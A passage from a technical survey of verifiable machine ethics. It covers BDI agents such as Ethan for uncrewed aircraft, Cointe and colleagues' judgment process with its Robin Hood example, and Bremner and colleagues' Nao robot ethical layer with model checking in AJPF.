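2. It collects the plans that apply to its current goal and leaves out any that it has already tried for that goal.
3. If none remain, it sends the planner the goal and the principles for the current context. The planner returns annotated plans, which the agent adds to its library.
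4. The agent selects the most ethical plan, records it as tried and turns it into an intention.
5. It executes the intention step by step while it continues to check its perceptions. If the plan fails, it returns to step 2.

The second scenario goes through the cycle several times. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and the agent switches from the cruise context to emergency avoidance. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right and waits. The intruder keeps coming. The agent has no untried plan left and calls the planner, which offers three:

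- Turn left, which violates the rule about turning right (rank 2).
- Make an emergency landing, which violates the 500-foot rule (rank 2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and other aircraft (rank 4).
- Return to base, which risks hitting other aircraft (rank 4).

The agent turns left first, because rank 2 is the least serious. The intruder matches this turn too. The remaining plans are equal at rank 4, but landing also endangers objects on the ground, so the agent returns to base and avoids the collision.

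The agent sends the planner the principles but not their ranking. Dennis and colleagues considered sending the whole policy and letting the planner return the best plan, but they preferred to keep the policy private. Without the ranking, the planner cannot search for the least unethical plan. It can only return several plans for the agent to choose from. The prototype avoids this problem because its planners are stand-ins that return a fixed list of plans for each scenario.

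The assumption that normal plans are ethical is also questionable. Suppose a glider is flying to the right of the aircraft when the intruder appears. A good pilot would break the rule and turn left at once. Ethan's agent calls the planner, which can choose to break a rule, only after its lawful plans have run out. It would therefore turn right first, despite the danger, unless the programmers had written a guard against this. Dennis and colleagues do not discuss this case, although pilots who break rules to save lives partly motivated their work.

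### What AJPF checked

AJPF could not refer to ethical principles directly, so Dennis and colleagues made the agent store as beliefs which plans apply, which it has tried and which principles each plan violates. They then checked the intruder scenario with its three plans fixed. The intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan could succeed or fail.

They checked one property for each of the four principles. With *φ*₃ for hitting objects on the ground and *φ*₄ for hitting other aircraft, the third property is

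□ (B concern(*φ*₃) → B others_violate([*φ*₃, *φ*₄]))

In words, if the agent believes that its chosen plan violates *φ*₃, it believes that every untried plan violates *φ*₃ or *φ*₄. Together, the four properties show that the agent violates a principle only when every other available plan violates one that is at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer, far less than the later consequence engine needed.

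These four properties do not cover the whole comparison rule. After the left turn fails, both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft. An agent that wrongly chose the emergency landing would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also violates *φ*₄. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can show that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

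In a second kind of check, described by Dennis and Slavkovik, the group removed the fixed plans and replaced the planner with a random component that annotated plans with any combination of violations. AJPF explored all the combinations and confirmed that the agent chose correctly according to its policy. This result is more general because it does not depend on how the planner works. Dennis and Fisher explained in 2018 that this is useful because, in exceptional circumstances, a system may need planning or learning techniques that are hard to verify. Ethan puts a verified choice after the unverified planner, so the planner can propose a bad plan, but the agent will not choose it if a better one is available and the annotations are right.

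Dennis and colleagues called the 2013 verification preliminary. They disliked adding beliefs just for the model checker, since beliefs can change how a program runs, and they left open how well the method scales. Ethan and the consequence engine both still come with the MCAPL framework, according to Dennis's 2024 manual.

### Trusting the annotations

As with the hospital robot, the proofs cover only the agent's choices given its beliefs, so they assume the annotations are correct. If the planner overlooks a cyclist on the supposedly empty road, it leaves the rank 5 violation out of the annotations and the agent lands there.

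Dennis and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2016, claiming only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The word "available" also limits the claim. The agent compares only the plans it receives, so if the planner doesn't produce a plan for landing on a lake, the agent can't choose one. The proof would still hold if every plan the planner returned were terrible.

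Dennis and Slavkovik found that most machine ethics systems implicitly assume such information is available, and they named "ethical situation awareness" as a key open problem. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher suggested dividing the task among several evidential reasoners, each assessing one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. A declarative arbiter would then choose among the options. This makes the sources of the annotations easier to examine separately, but someone still has to build a component that can recognise a threat to a person's privacy or dignity. Dennis and Fisher said that the architecture solved none of the problems they had listed.

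### Who sets the ranking

Dennis and colleagues say that the agent chooses its actions autonomously, but people have to supply its principles and rank them. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the approach is based on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that no absolute moral theory was possible and proposed a set of duties instead. But Ross left people to judge which duty matters most in a particular case, whereas Ethan uses a fixed order for a whole phase of flight.

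The researchers' rankings are not fully consistent. Their general policy treats damage to the aircraft as more serious than damage to other property, but in the fuel scenario it ranks lowest, below damage to infrastructure and objects on the ground. The agent would choose the road under either order, but a regulator would want to know which one applies.

A third scenario contains a more dangerous discrepancy. An aircraft's brakes fail while it lines up on a runway. It can turn left and damage itself (rank 1) and the runway lights (2), turn right and damage itself (1) and hit a member of staff (3), or continue into a crewed aircraft that is crossing ahead (4). Higher ranks are worse, so the agent turns left. However, the printed program reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damaging the aircraft and 1 to hitting the crewed aircraft. With those ranks, an agent following the published comparison rule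 would continue into the crewed aircraft. This is probably a mistake in the listing, since the program for the intruder scenario has its ranks in the correct order.

Model checking can catch a mistake in the program's ranking if engineers write the property from the ranking they intended. If they copy the ranking from the program, the property will contain the same mistake, and an agent that follows the wrong policy will pass the check.

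One proposed safeguard is to have the people affected approve the ranking. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher argued that approval is not enough, because people can accept a set of rules without foreseeing its consequences, as with the smart home that would not evacuate. They recommend also checking scenarios in which the right choice is clear. For an emergency landing, they used four principles (do not harm people, animals, the aircraft itself or property) and four plans: landing in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people. They used AJPF to check every combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only when no empty field was available.

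The check also shows how much the result depends on the choice of principles. With only four principles, choosing the road or the power lines violates only "do not damage property", so the two options tie. The longer list from 2013 separates them. Dennis and Fisher also imagine systems that learn a ranking from their users. Such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report when a user's preferences conflict with ordinary ethics.

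Separate rankings for each context create another problem when two contexts overlap. If one context ranks *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ and the other ranks *φ*₁ and *φ*₃, the agent cannot compare *φ*₂ with *φ*₃. For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues proposed that the agent send its general principles to a second agent representing the new surroundings and receive concrete ones in return. They left both overlapping and unknown contexts to future work, and Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues later studied changes of context in a different system.

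### Ranks without weights

Ethan records whether a plan risks violating a principle, but not how likely or severe the violation is. Landing in a field with one person at its far edge and landing in a field with a hundred people both violate "do not collide with people", so they tie at rank 5. Ethan also treats a one-in-a-million risk of hitting someone as worse than the near-certain destruction of a power line that supplies a hospital. The declarative consequence engine adds up severities, so it can at least distinguish one casualty from two.

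Designers can reduce the problem by adding principles. "Do not land in a crowd" could rank above "do not land near people", and "do not cut power to a hospital" could rank above both. But each distinction needs its own entry in the policy, and the planner has to recognise each one.

In 2013, Dennis and colleagues considered their ordering sufficient for the time being, and Dennis and Fisher defended it more fully in 2018. They argued that numerical optimisation makes decisions harder to understand and verify, though they found it tempting for handling several goals. A ranking also spares the designers from deciding how many power lines are worth one injury. This defence is strongest when the agent must choose between clearly different kinds of harm, as in the fuel scenario. It is weaker when every plan carries some small risk to people, as is common for an aircraft over a town, because the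 highest rank then no longer separates the plans. In the same paper, Dennis and Fisher conceded that researchers did not yet understand how far annotations need to include severity and uncertainty.

The agent also compares plans one at a time, without considering which options would remain if a plan failed. In the intruder scenario, turning left uses time the agent may need to return to base. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists sequences of actions and moral uncertainty among the open questions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) says that most existing systems choose greedily in this way and argues that they should consider future decisions.

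## BDI agents that judge acts by values, moral rules and past cases

Dennis and colleagues gave their aircraft agent one ranked list of things to avoid. The French research project ETHICAA divided an agent's ethics into two parts. One part contains values and moral rules, which determine whether an option is good or bad, and the other contains principles for choosing the right option when morals, desires and abilities conflict. An agent can apply both parts to its own options and to the conduct of other agents. Earlier, in 2009, two groups had added ethics to BDI agents in other ways.

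### Two forerunners

Vincent Wiegel and Jan van den Berg combined moral theory with multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, and with modal logic, which has operators such as "ought" and "knows". *SophoLab* (Wiegel, 2007) had already presented a software laboratory for testing philosophical theories. According to *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), the laboratory's agents extend the BDI model with a logic of obligation, knowledge and action. They run in JACK, a commercial agent language built on Java.

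The added logic lets a designer write duties as constraints on an agent's behaviour, but it helps less when duties conflict. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that Wiegel and van den Berg only suggest that the agent adopt a less restrictive model of behaviour in such cases.

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009) started from experience. Their Casuist BDI-Agent takes its name from casuistry, the practice of settling moral questions by comparing them with earlier cases. It adds a memory of cases to the BDI agent. In a companion paper, they describe a program that sells goods in a shop and uses the memory like this:

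1. The agent describes its situation, including its current beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. It searches the memory for a similar case. Each case records a problem, what the agent did and an ethical score for the result.
3. If it finds a case with a good score, it does the same thing again. Otherwise it chooses an option that serves its goals.
4. It collects feedback from the people affected, calculates a score and stores the new case.

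In their example, a customer asks for an item with certain properties, and the shop has only a similar one. The seller finds no relevant case. Its goal is to increase income, so it conceals the difference and makes the sale. The customer later reports average pleasure (0.6) for an average time (0.6), and high displeasure (0.8) for a short time (0.4). The score is pleasure times duration, minus displeasure times duration:

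0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.04

Anything below 0.2 counts as "full unethical", so the seller will not conceal such details again.

The formula doesn't support the verdict, though most people would agree with it. The score is positive, so the customer got slightly more pleasure than displeasure from the sale. On the same scale, an act that gives someone average pleasure for an average time and harms nobody scores 0.36, which counts as "unethical". The method also depends on the customer discovering the deception. A customer who never noticed would report no displeasure, and the seller could store the trick as a success.

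Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee work through the example on paper and report no experiment. They call the system "preliminary and imperfect". GenEth, by contrast, relies on ethicists for its verdicts.

### The good and the right

Cointe and colleagues build their agents on a distinction from moral philosophy between a theory of the good and a theory of the right. A theory of the good specifies which acts are good or bad. In their agents, it consists of moral values, such as honesty, and moral rules, such as "lying is evil". A theory of the right specifies which option is acceptable to choose, all things considered. In their example, a starving orphan steals an apple from a supermarket. The theft is bad by most people's moral rules, but some philosophers accept it as right in that situation.

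Separating the two makes it easier to see where agents disagree. Two agents may share the rule against theft but disagree about the orphan because they use different principles. Cointe and colleagues also separate values from desires, so that an agent can explain whether it acted from duty or desire.

Cointe and colleagues use the term "ethical principle" differently from the way it is used in Ethan. "Do not harm people" is a principle in Ethan, but they would call it a moral rule. For them, an ethical principle is a test that combines morality with what the agent wants and is able to do.

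### Four stages of judgment

The ethical judgment process has four stages, which use a BDI agent's beliefs and desires:

1. *Awareness.* The agent forms beliefs about the current situation and updates its desires.
2. *Evaluation.* Each option has a list of conditions and consequences. The agent works out which options would satisfy a desire and which are possible, meaning that their conditions hold.
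3. *Moral evaluation.* The agent uses its values and moral rules to work out which options are moral. An option can be moral even if the agent doesn't want it or can't carry it out.
4. *Ethical evaluation.* The agent applies each ethical principle to each option, with true or false as the result. It then uses its ranking of the principles to select the rightful option or options.

The third stage needs two kinds of entry. The first links an act to a value:

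⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩

In words, giving something to α is generous if the agent believes that α is poor. The second kind is a moral rule, which attaches a verdict to an act or a value in a given situation:

⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨\_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩

This means that being honest with a liar is quite good. The underscore stands for any act.

Because each rule includes a situation, the same act can be good in one context and bad in another. The declarative consequence engine could not make this distinction. Boissier and colleagues show why it matters in a related model, in which an agent builds arguments for and against its options. The agent monitors a patient who is endangering their own health and asks it not to tell the physician. Honesty always matters, but privacy matters only while the patient's health is not at risk. Because another rule requires the agent to inform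 the physician about such a risk, it has to do so, and it cannot honestly assure the patient that it has kept the secret.

### The fugitive in the house

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the fourth stage with a case based on Benjamin Constant's objection to Immanuel Kant's ethics. A fugitive is hiding in the agent's house. A pursuer who wants to kill the fugitive asks where he is, and threatens to kill the agent if it does not cooperate. The agent has two moral rules, "prevent murders" and "don't lie", and it wants to avoid trouble with the pursuer. It can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

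It knows three ethical principles:

- *P1:* Do what is possible and favoured by at least one moral rule or desire.
- *P2:* Avoid anything that a moral rule forbids.
- *P3:* Follow the doctrine of double effect. This allows an act with a bad effect if the act itself is good or neutral, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a serious enough reason to accept it.

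| Option | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | ✓ | × | ✓ |
| Lie | ✓ | × | × |
| Refuse to answer | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Telling the truth fails P2, presumably because it helps the pursuer commit murder, but Cointe and colleagues count it as acceptable under P3. They do not work through the doctrine's four conditions, and a moral philosopher might dispute whether the agent's own safety is a serious enough reason.

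Suppose the agent ranks P3 first, then P2, then P1. Telling the truth and refusing both satisfy P3, so if the agent stops there, it faces what Cointe and colleagues call a dilemma. If it uses P2 to break the tie, it chooses to refuse.

Refusing satisfies all three principles, so it wins under any ranking when ties are broken this way. But the pursuer has threatened to kill the agent for refusing. In the table, refusing breaks no moral rule, although it may also lead to a murder.

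If the agent cannot refuse, telling the truth satisfies every principle that lying satisfies, and P3 as well. With the same tie-breaking rule, the agent gives the fugitive away under every ranking of the principles. Constant used his case to attack that conclusion. Much of the problem comes from P2, which treats all moral rules alike, so an agent that lies fails it as completely as one that helps a murderer. A ranking of the moral rules themselves, like Ethan's, could put saving a life above honesty. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their principles need more precise definitions to capture philosophers' theories.

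### Robin Hood in answer set programming

Cointe and colleagues implemented the process in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the programmer writes facts and rules without specifying the steps of a calculation. A solver program then searches for answer sets, collections of statements that fit all the rules and that the rules justify.

The main agent in the program is Robin Hood. He believes that Paul is the only poor agent and that Prince John is rich. He wants to court Marian, who is unmarried, and to steal from anyone rich. The agents can give, steal, tax, court or wait. Three of the rules, simplified and with clearer names, are:

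```
possible(give, Giver, Receiver)  :- Giver != Receiver, not poor(Giver).
generous(Giver, give, Receiver)  :- Giver != Receiver.
moral(Act, Receiver)             :- generous(robin_hood, Act, Receiver),
                                    poor(Receiver).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The first rule belongs to the second stage of the process and lets an agent give to another agent if nothing shows that the giver is poor. The other two rules belong to the third stage. They classify giving as generous and make generous acts towards the poor moral for Robin. The solver concludes that giving to Paul is moral.

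Answer set programming has two kinds of negation, and the program uses both. `not` means that the solver cannot establish a statement, while a minus sign means that the statement is false. The program can therefore distinguish immoral acts from acts that no moral rule covers. For Robin, taxing Paul is immoral, whereas waiting is neither moral nor immoral.

For the fourth stage, Robin has six ethical principles, ranked from best to worst. Boissier and colleagues explain them informally, and all except the last also require that the option has no immoral consequences:

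1. The option is possible, desired and moral.
2. It is possible and moral but not desired.
3. It is possible and desired.
4. It is possible and moral.
5. It is possible and not unwanted.
6. It is possible and desired, even if it is immoral.

(Boissier and colleagues describe the sixth principle as covering any possible option that is "not undesirable". Their own results fit only if it means an option that Robin actually desires.)

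The table shows the highest principle that each option satisfies:

| Option | Highest principle satisfied |
|---|---|
| Give to Paul | 2 |
| Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian | 3 |
| Wait, give to anyone else, steal from Marian or Little John | 5 |

The program finds the highest-ranked principle that at least one option satisfies, and returns every option that satisfies it. No option satisfies the first principle, because Robin does not want to give to Paul. Only giving to Paul satisfies the second principle, so that is the rightful act.

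The ranking matters here, unlike in the case of the fugitive, because the second and third principles give opposite verdicts on giving to Paul and on courting Marian. If Robin ranked the third principle above the second, the program would return three rightful acts: stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian. It could not choose among them, because the Robin Hood code does not use lower principles to break ties.

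The last principle would let Robin do something immoral that he wants to do. The program would use it only if no harmless option were available, and Robin can always wait. But the rest of the table shows how much the ranking depends on the moral rules, which the solver applies as written, even where they have gaps. Stealing from Marian ranks level with waiting, apparently because Robin's rules condemn ungenerous acts only when the victim is poor.

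The example omits the first stage. Cointe and colleagues wrote Robin's beliefs directly into the program, so Robin does not have to work out from observations who is poor.

### Judging another agent

To judge someone else, an agent runs the same process and compares the result with what the other agent did. If the act is among the rightful options, the agent judges it rightful, and if it is among the moral options, the agent judges it moral. The result depends on whose beliefs, rules and principles go into the process. Cointe and colleagues distinguish judgments by how much the judging agent takes over from the one it judges:

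| Judgment | Taken from the judged agent | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing except the act | Agents cannot or will not communicate |
| Aware of the situation | Beliefs and desires | Allowing for a mistaken belief |
| Aware of the theory of the good | Values and moral rules | Judging a physician by a medical code |
| Aware of the theory of the right | Principles and their ranking | Estimating how the other agent would judge one's own acts |
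| Fully informed | All of these | Checking whether an agent follows its own ethics |

In the program, Little John gives to Peter. Robin first judges him blindly and finds him unethical, because Robin's own rightful act is giving to Paul. The programmers then replace Robin's beliefs with Little John's beliefs that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Robin runs the process again with the same values and now judges Little John ethical for the same act.

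This second judgment is fairer to an agent that made an honest mistake, but it is equally lenient towards a careless one, because the process accepts the other agent's beliefs without checking whether they were justified. Little John, for example, would be judged just as leniently if he had seen Peter's full purse and ignored it.

The blind judgment is harsh, because the code classes an agent as ethical only if its act matches one that the judging agent would itself consider rightful. With Robin's beliefs and ranking, the only such act is giving to Paul. Robin would therefore judge Little John unethical for waiting, just as he would for courting Marian. People usually accept some acts as permissible even if they aren't the best available, but the code has no such category. The separate verdict on whether an act is moral doesn't provide one, because waiting isn't moral under Robin's rules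 either.

A fully informed judgment has a different weakness. Prince John might want to be rich, have no rule against taxing the poor and rank his desires first. Robin would find the taxes rightful if he used all of Prince John's beliefs, rules and principles, but this would show only that Prince John's acts are consistent with them. To criticise Prince John, Robin has to compare this result with one based on his own ethics, and the model has no neutral standard for choosing between the two.

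### Beyond self-control

A governor that checks only its own robot's options can't help the robot decide whom to trust. Cointe and colleagues want agents to be able to judge others before cooperating with or punishing them. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* develops this idea with a model in which each agent uses the judgment process to form an image of how ethically the others behave. This image then guides cooperation.

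Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier later applied the process to finance, where the owners of different trading programs may have different values. They built it into BDI agents that trade assets according to the moral and ethical preferences of the people they act for. *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, 2016) gives an example principle, much like Robin's third, that counts an option as right if it is possible, desired and not immoral. An agent that ranked this principle first could buy any asset it wanted unless the purchase was immoral under one of its moral rules.

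To judge a competitor with any understanding, a trading agent needs to know what the competitor believes and values. Cointe and colleagues leave open how it would find out, but mention direct communication and inference from behaviour among other possibilities. A competitor that cheats has good reason to misreport its beliefs, because it will be judged less harshly if it seems to have made an honest mistake. Inferring beliefs and values from behaviour is also difficult, because many combinations of beliefs, desires and principles can lead to the same purchase.

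The agents must also share a vocabulary of values and moral verdicts. Without one, two agents may both list "fairness" as a value but attach it to different acts. Cointe and colleagues assume a shared vocabulary and suggest that later work could allow several.

The process judges each act separately, so even with perfect information an agent could not recognise a series of small, individually harmless trades as part of a fraud. The process also has no degrees of desire or rightness, so it can classify an act as unethical but not measure how unethical it is. Cointe and colleagues planned to add such measures, partly so that agents could tell how similar their ethics are. They tested the process on the small Robin Hood program but did not prove general properties of it, whereas Dennis and colleagues did prove such properties for Ethan.

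An agent may also judge another party's decision without having the power to stop it. Boissier and colleagues modelled an uncrewed aircraft that has to crash on either a village or an outpost. The agent on board chooses the outpost to minimise civilian casualties, but the human operator chooses the village to spare relatives. The agent is in control at first, but the operator has the right to take control back. In one possible ending, the operator does so, and the aircraft crashes on the village.

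## A simulating robot with a BDI agent as its ethical judge

Before 2019, verified ethical agents existed only in software, and the robots that simulated their options ran unverified ethical code. Bremner and colleagues combined the two approaches. They kept the Nao robots, simulation and arena from Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, but replaced the numerical score with a BDI agent that judges the simulated outcomes by explicit rules. Their paper appeared in March 2019 in an issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE* on machine ethics.

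Bremner and colleagues want a robot's ethical reasoning to be proactive, transparent and verifiable. They argue for verification on the grounds that people already expect engineers to validate safety-critical systems to a high standard. They would apply the same standard to any system that can damage a value its community considers important, such as privacy or dignity. The robot they built, however, deals only with physical danger and obedience.

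### Four modules

The ethical layer has four modules. A simulation module predicts what each option would lead to, a planner module invents further options, and an ethical decision module chooses among them all. The fourth, the ethical black box, records what the others do. About once a second, the layer goes through these steps:

1. The robot's controller proposes its options. In the experiments, these were walking to object A and walking to object B.
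2. The simulation module simulates each option and measures the outcome.
3. The ethical decision module checks whether any option keeps the human far enough from danger. If one does, the layer skips the next step.
4. The planner module generates three more options, and the simulation module tests them too.
5. The ethical decision module selects the most ethical option from the full set and passes it on for execution.

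The simulation uses the same straight paths and half-metre stopping distance as Vanderelst and Winfield's, and assumes that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous. To guess where the human is going, the robot extends a line in the human's direction of travel and picks the object closest to that line.

For each option, the module reports five numbers: the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective, how long the robot would wait for the human at the interception point, and how far the robot would walk. It does not combine them into a single score, which would be harder to read and to model-check.

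### How predicted danger produces three new options

Suppose again that a patient is walking towards the open lift shaft and the controller proposes only the two routes to the ward. In the simulation, the patient reaches the shaft whichever route the robot takes. The decision module then adds a belief that it needs proactive options, and this belief enables a rule that calls the planner.

The planner looks for places where the robot could stand in the human's way. It finds the earliest point on the predicted path that the robot can reach in time, then adds two equally spaced points further along. In the experiments, the robot walked at about 0.04 metres per second and the proxy human at about 0.02. A point *x* is therefore within reach if

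distance(robot, *x*) / 0.04 ≤ distance(human, *x*) / 0.02

so the robot can be up to twice as far from the point as the human is.

Bremner and colleagues kept the number of points small so that the robot could react quickly. Unlike the 2017 version of the Ethical Layer, this one does not rely on the controller to generate the rescue action.

The method works only for this kind of danger. Every option is a place to walk to, so the robot cannot call out a warning, and someone has to write a new procedure for each new type of harm. Bremner and colleagues concede that this heuristic does not generalise well and probably misses the best solution even in their own test. They suggest using Bayesian optimisation, a learning method, to search for promising plans. Bayesian optimisation needs an overall score to guide the search, so it would bring back the kind of formula they had just removed. The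 formula would only suggest options, though, and the robot would still use the rules to choose among them.

### BDIPython

The decision module runs in BDIPython, the Python library that Bremner and colleagues wrote for BDI agents. A BDI agent is an ordinary Python object, and the rest of the robot's program acts as its environment. The agent keeps its beliefs in a Python dictionary, a table that links names to values:

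```
{"danger_close": 1,  "task": ["t1", "t2", "t3"]}
```

The four beliefs in this dictionary are that danger is close and that `t1`, `t2` and `t3` are available options. The library also provides a dictionary for goals, but the ethical module does not use it because the module judges options rather than bringing about an outcome of its own.

Each rule consists of two Python functions, a guard and a body, and the agent executes the body if the guard succeeds. The guard can also pick the best of several options using a comparison that the programmer supplies. An option is best only if it beats every other one. If no option does, the guard fails and the agent selects nothing.

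The module has two such rules, one for when the agent believes the human is close to danger and one for when it does not. Each rule adds the selected option to the agent's beliefs as its current task, where the robot's action layer looks it up.

BDIPython also addresses a problem with the earlier consequence engine, whose verified model gave very different results from the physical robots. Bremner and colleagues concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from Python code that mixes the ethics with everything else. The library encourages programmers to keep the ethical rules separate, and a translator automatically turns those rules into a model for AJPF.

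### The decision rule

The agent compares options in a strict priority order based on Asimov's laws, which again serve only as a test code:

1. How close does the option leave the human to danger?
2. How far does it leave the robot from the objective that a human has ordered?
3. How close does it leave the robot to danger?
4. If the human is far from danger, how long would the robot wait at the interception point (longer is better)? If the human is close to danger, how far would the robot have to walk (shorter is better)?

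The fourth comparison adds to Asimov's laws. A long wait protects against errors in the predicted arrival times. A short walk reduces the risk that the robot falls on the way, which is a real concern with a Nao.

Without further provision, the agent would almost never get past the first comparison, since two options rarely leave the human at exactly the same distance from danger. The first three comparisons therefore have thresholds, and two options tie if both are good enough. One way to write this is to calculate how far an option misses the threshold:

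shortfall = max(0, threshold − distance), for a distance from danger

shortfall = max(0, distance − threshold), for the distance from the objective

The option with the smaller shortfall wins, and the agent moves to the next comparison only if the shortfalls are equal.

This follows the verbal description by Bremner and colleagues. The formal definition in their accepted manuscript has the inequality signs reversed, which would make the better of two options the one that brings the human closer to danger. The robots did the opposite in the experiments, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

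Thresholds make the robot less sensitive to small changes in the sensor data, but only among good options. If every option leaves the human too close to danger, a one-centimetre difference in the human's distance from danger outweighs both a direct order and the loss of the robot.

The thresholds also determine part of the robot's ethics. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more inclined to protect itself. They say that clear labels let an observer see the effect of each number. That is a fair claim for three thresholds with plain names, but choosing the right values still takes judgement.

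### Three options at the lift shaft

Suppose someone orders the hospital robot to go to the ward while a patient is walking towards the lift shaft. The thresholds are 1.5 metres for both distances from danger and 0.5 metres for the objective, as in most of the experiments. The robot has three options:

| Option | Patient to shaft | Robot to ward | Robot to shaft | Wait | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
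| Drive to the ward | 0 m | 0 m | 4.0 m | none | 5.0 m |
| Block the patient early | 2.5 m | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | 1 s | 1.0 m |
| Block the patient late | 1.8 m | 3.9 m | 1.3 m | 4 s | 1.4 m |

Driving to the ward misses the threshold for the patient by 1.5 metres. Both ways of blocking meet it, so they rank equally and above driving to the ward, although blocking early leaves the patient 70 centimetres further from the shaft.

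The agent then compares distances to the ward. Blocking early falls 3.5 metres short and blocking late falls 3.4 metres short, so the robot blocks late. Neither option carries out the order to go to the ward, yet because of that order the robot chooses the option that brings it and the patient closer to the shaft. It does so for a difference of ten centimetres, which the person who gave the order would hardly care about.

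If nobody has given an order, the agent skips the objective and compares how much danger each option poses to the robot. Blocking late leaves the robot 1.3 metres from the shaft, which is 20 centimetres too close, so the robot blocks early.

When the two danger thresholds are lowered to one metre and the robot still has no order, blocking early and blocking late tie on every comparison except the last. The robot then blocks late if it believes the patient is far from danger, because it would have four seconds to spare instead of one. If it believes the patient is close to danger, it blocks early, because the drive is shorter.

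Changing the patient's threshold affects the robot's behaviour just as much, even if the order of the laws stays the same. If that order is in force and the designers require two metres for the patient, blocking late falls 20 centimetres short of the threshold, so the robot blocks early.

### Five experiments on two Naos

As in Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, one Nao ran the ethical layer and another played the human in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. The programmers had labelled object A dangerous and object B safe.

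| Experiment | Proxy human | Robot's objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, no order | Robot goes to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, by order | Robot goes to A |
| Save human | Walks to A | B, no order | Robot stops the proxy, then goes to B |
| Save human and obey | Walks to A | A, by order | Robot stops the proxy, then goes to A |
| Save human with the added rules | Walks to A | B, no order | Robot stops the proxy closer to A, then goes to B |

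The first four repeat Vanderelst and Winfield's designs, with the waiting and walking rules switched off. In all four, the new robot gave the results that Asimov's laws require.

In "save human", the agent could choose either of the two objects or one of three interception points. Going to either object, or to the last interception point, would have let the proxy come within 1.5 metres of A. The two earlier points were safe enough for the proxy but not for the robot. The robot chose the earlier of those two, which was further from danger. Its walking speed differed from the simulation's prediction, so it met the proxy from the side instead of standing in its path. The rescue still worked because the layer kept updating the target.

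Bremner and colleagues report that the robot initially behaved the same way when the proxy had ordered it to go to A, but the decision rule suggests that its behaviour should differ. Both safe interception points were too far from A to count as obeying, but the later one was closer, so the robot should choose it, just as the hospital robot blocks late. The rescue would succeed at either point.

In the last experiment, the robot also used the waiting rule. It chose the later interception point and stood on the proxy's path before the proxy arrived. This interception depended less on exact timing, but it happened much closer to the danger and left less room for a second attempt. The comparison with "save human" doesn't isolate the effect of the waiting rule, because the small arena forced Bremner and colleagues to reduce the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre at the same time. None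 of the experiments tested the rule about short walks.

Each result comes from a single trial, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several with the same settings. They do not give the number of trials or of failures, so the experiments show that the robot can behave as intended, but not how reliably it does. By contrast, the 33 runs with two e-pucks to rescue revealed a weakness that one well-chosen run would not have shown.

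The new architecture does not solve the problem of two people in danger either. There was only one proxy human, and the rule has one figure for human danger.

### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash. Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed an equivalent for robots in 2017, and the black box module puts the proposal into practice. For each decision it stores, with a time stamp:

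- the positions of both robots
- the options and their five measurements
- the agent's beliefs
- the rule that the agent executed
- the result of each comparison between options
- the option that went to the controller

The published accounts of the five experiments come directly from these logs. In "obedience", for instance, the log shows that the agent believed it had an order, that A was within the threshold for the objective and B was not, and that the agent never compared the robot's own danger. An investigator would learn from this that the robot walked into danger because of the order, not because it had failed to recognise it.

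If a programmer had wrongly marked A as safe, though, the log would show a sound decision based on a false belief.

Bremner and colleagues read the logs themselves. They did not test whether an accident investigator or an ordinary user could understand them, as transparency would require outside the laboratory. They note that restricted access is another obstacle, since makers of partly autonomous cars had let only their own experts see recorded data. They argue that outsiders should be able to inspect it despite the companies' fears about liability.

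### What AJPF checked with two options

AJPF checked the decision module without the simulation, the planner or the robot. As in the earlier verifications, an environment supplied every combination of inputs, which here were whether danger is close and how the options compare on each measurement. With two options, each of the first three comparisons has three possible results, because either option can win or they can tie. That makes 3³ = 27 combinations. The belief about danger and the comparisons of waiting and walking multiply that number further.

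Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each of Asimov's laws. In words, if the agent selects an option, the following is always true of the alternative:

- *First Law:* The alternative is no better for the human. Either the selected option keeps the human far enough from danger, or the alternative leaves the human in greater danger.
- *Second Law:* If the alternative would bring the robot closer to its ordered objective, it would also put the human in more danger.
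- *Third Law:* If the alternative would be safer for the robot, it would either leave the robot further from its objective or put the human in more danger.

All three held. The model had 1,192 states, and the checks took 43, 48 and 52 seconds on a desktop computer.

In the accepted manuscript, two of the printed formulas do not match these descriptions. The First Law formula requires that the selected option is never better for the human than the alternative, but a correct robot violates this whenever it rescues the human. The Third Law formula swaps the human's danger and the robot's danger. A correct program satisfies that version trivially, because it applies only when the agent has selected the worse option for the human. If the comparison symbol meant "worse" instead of "better", the First Law formula would be right, but the other two would fail.

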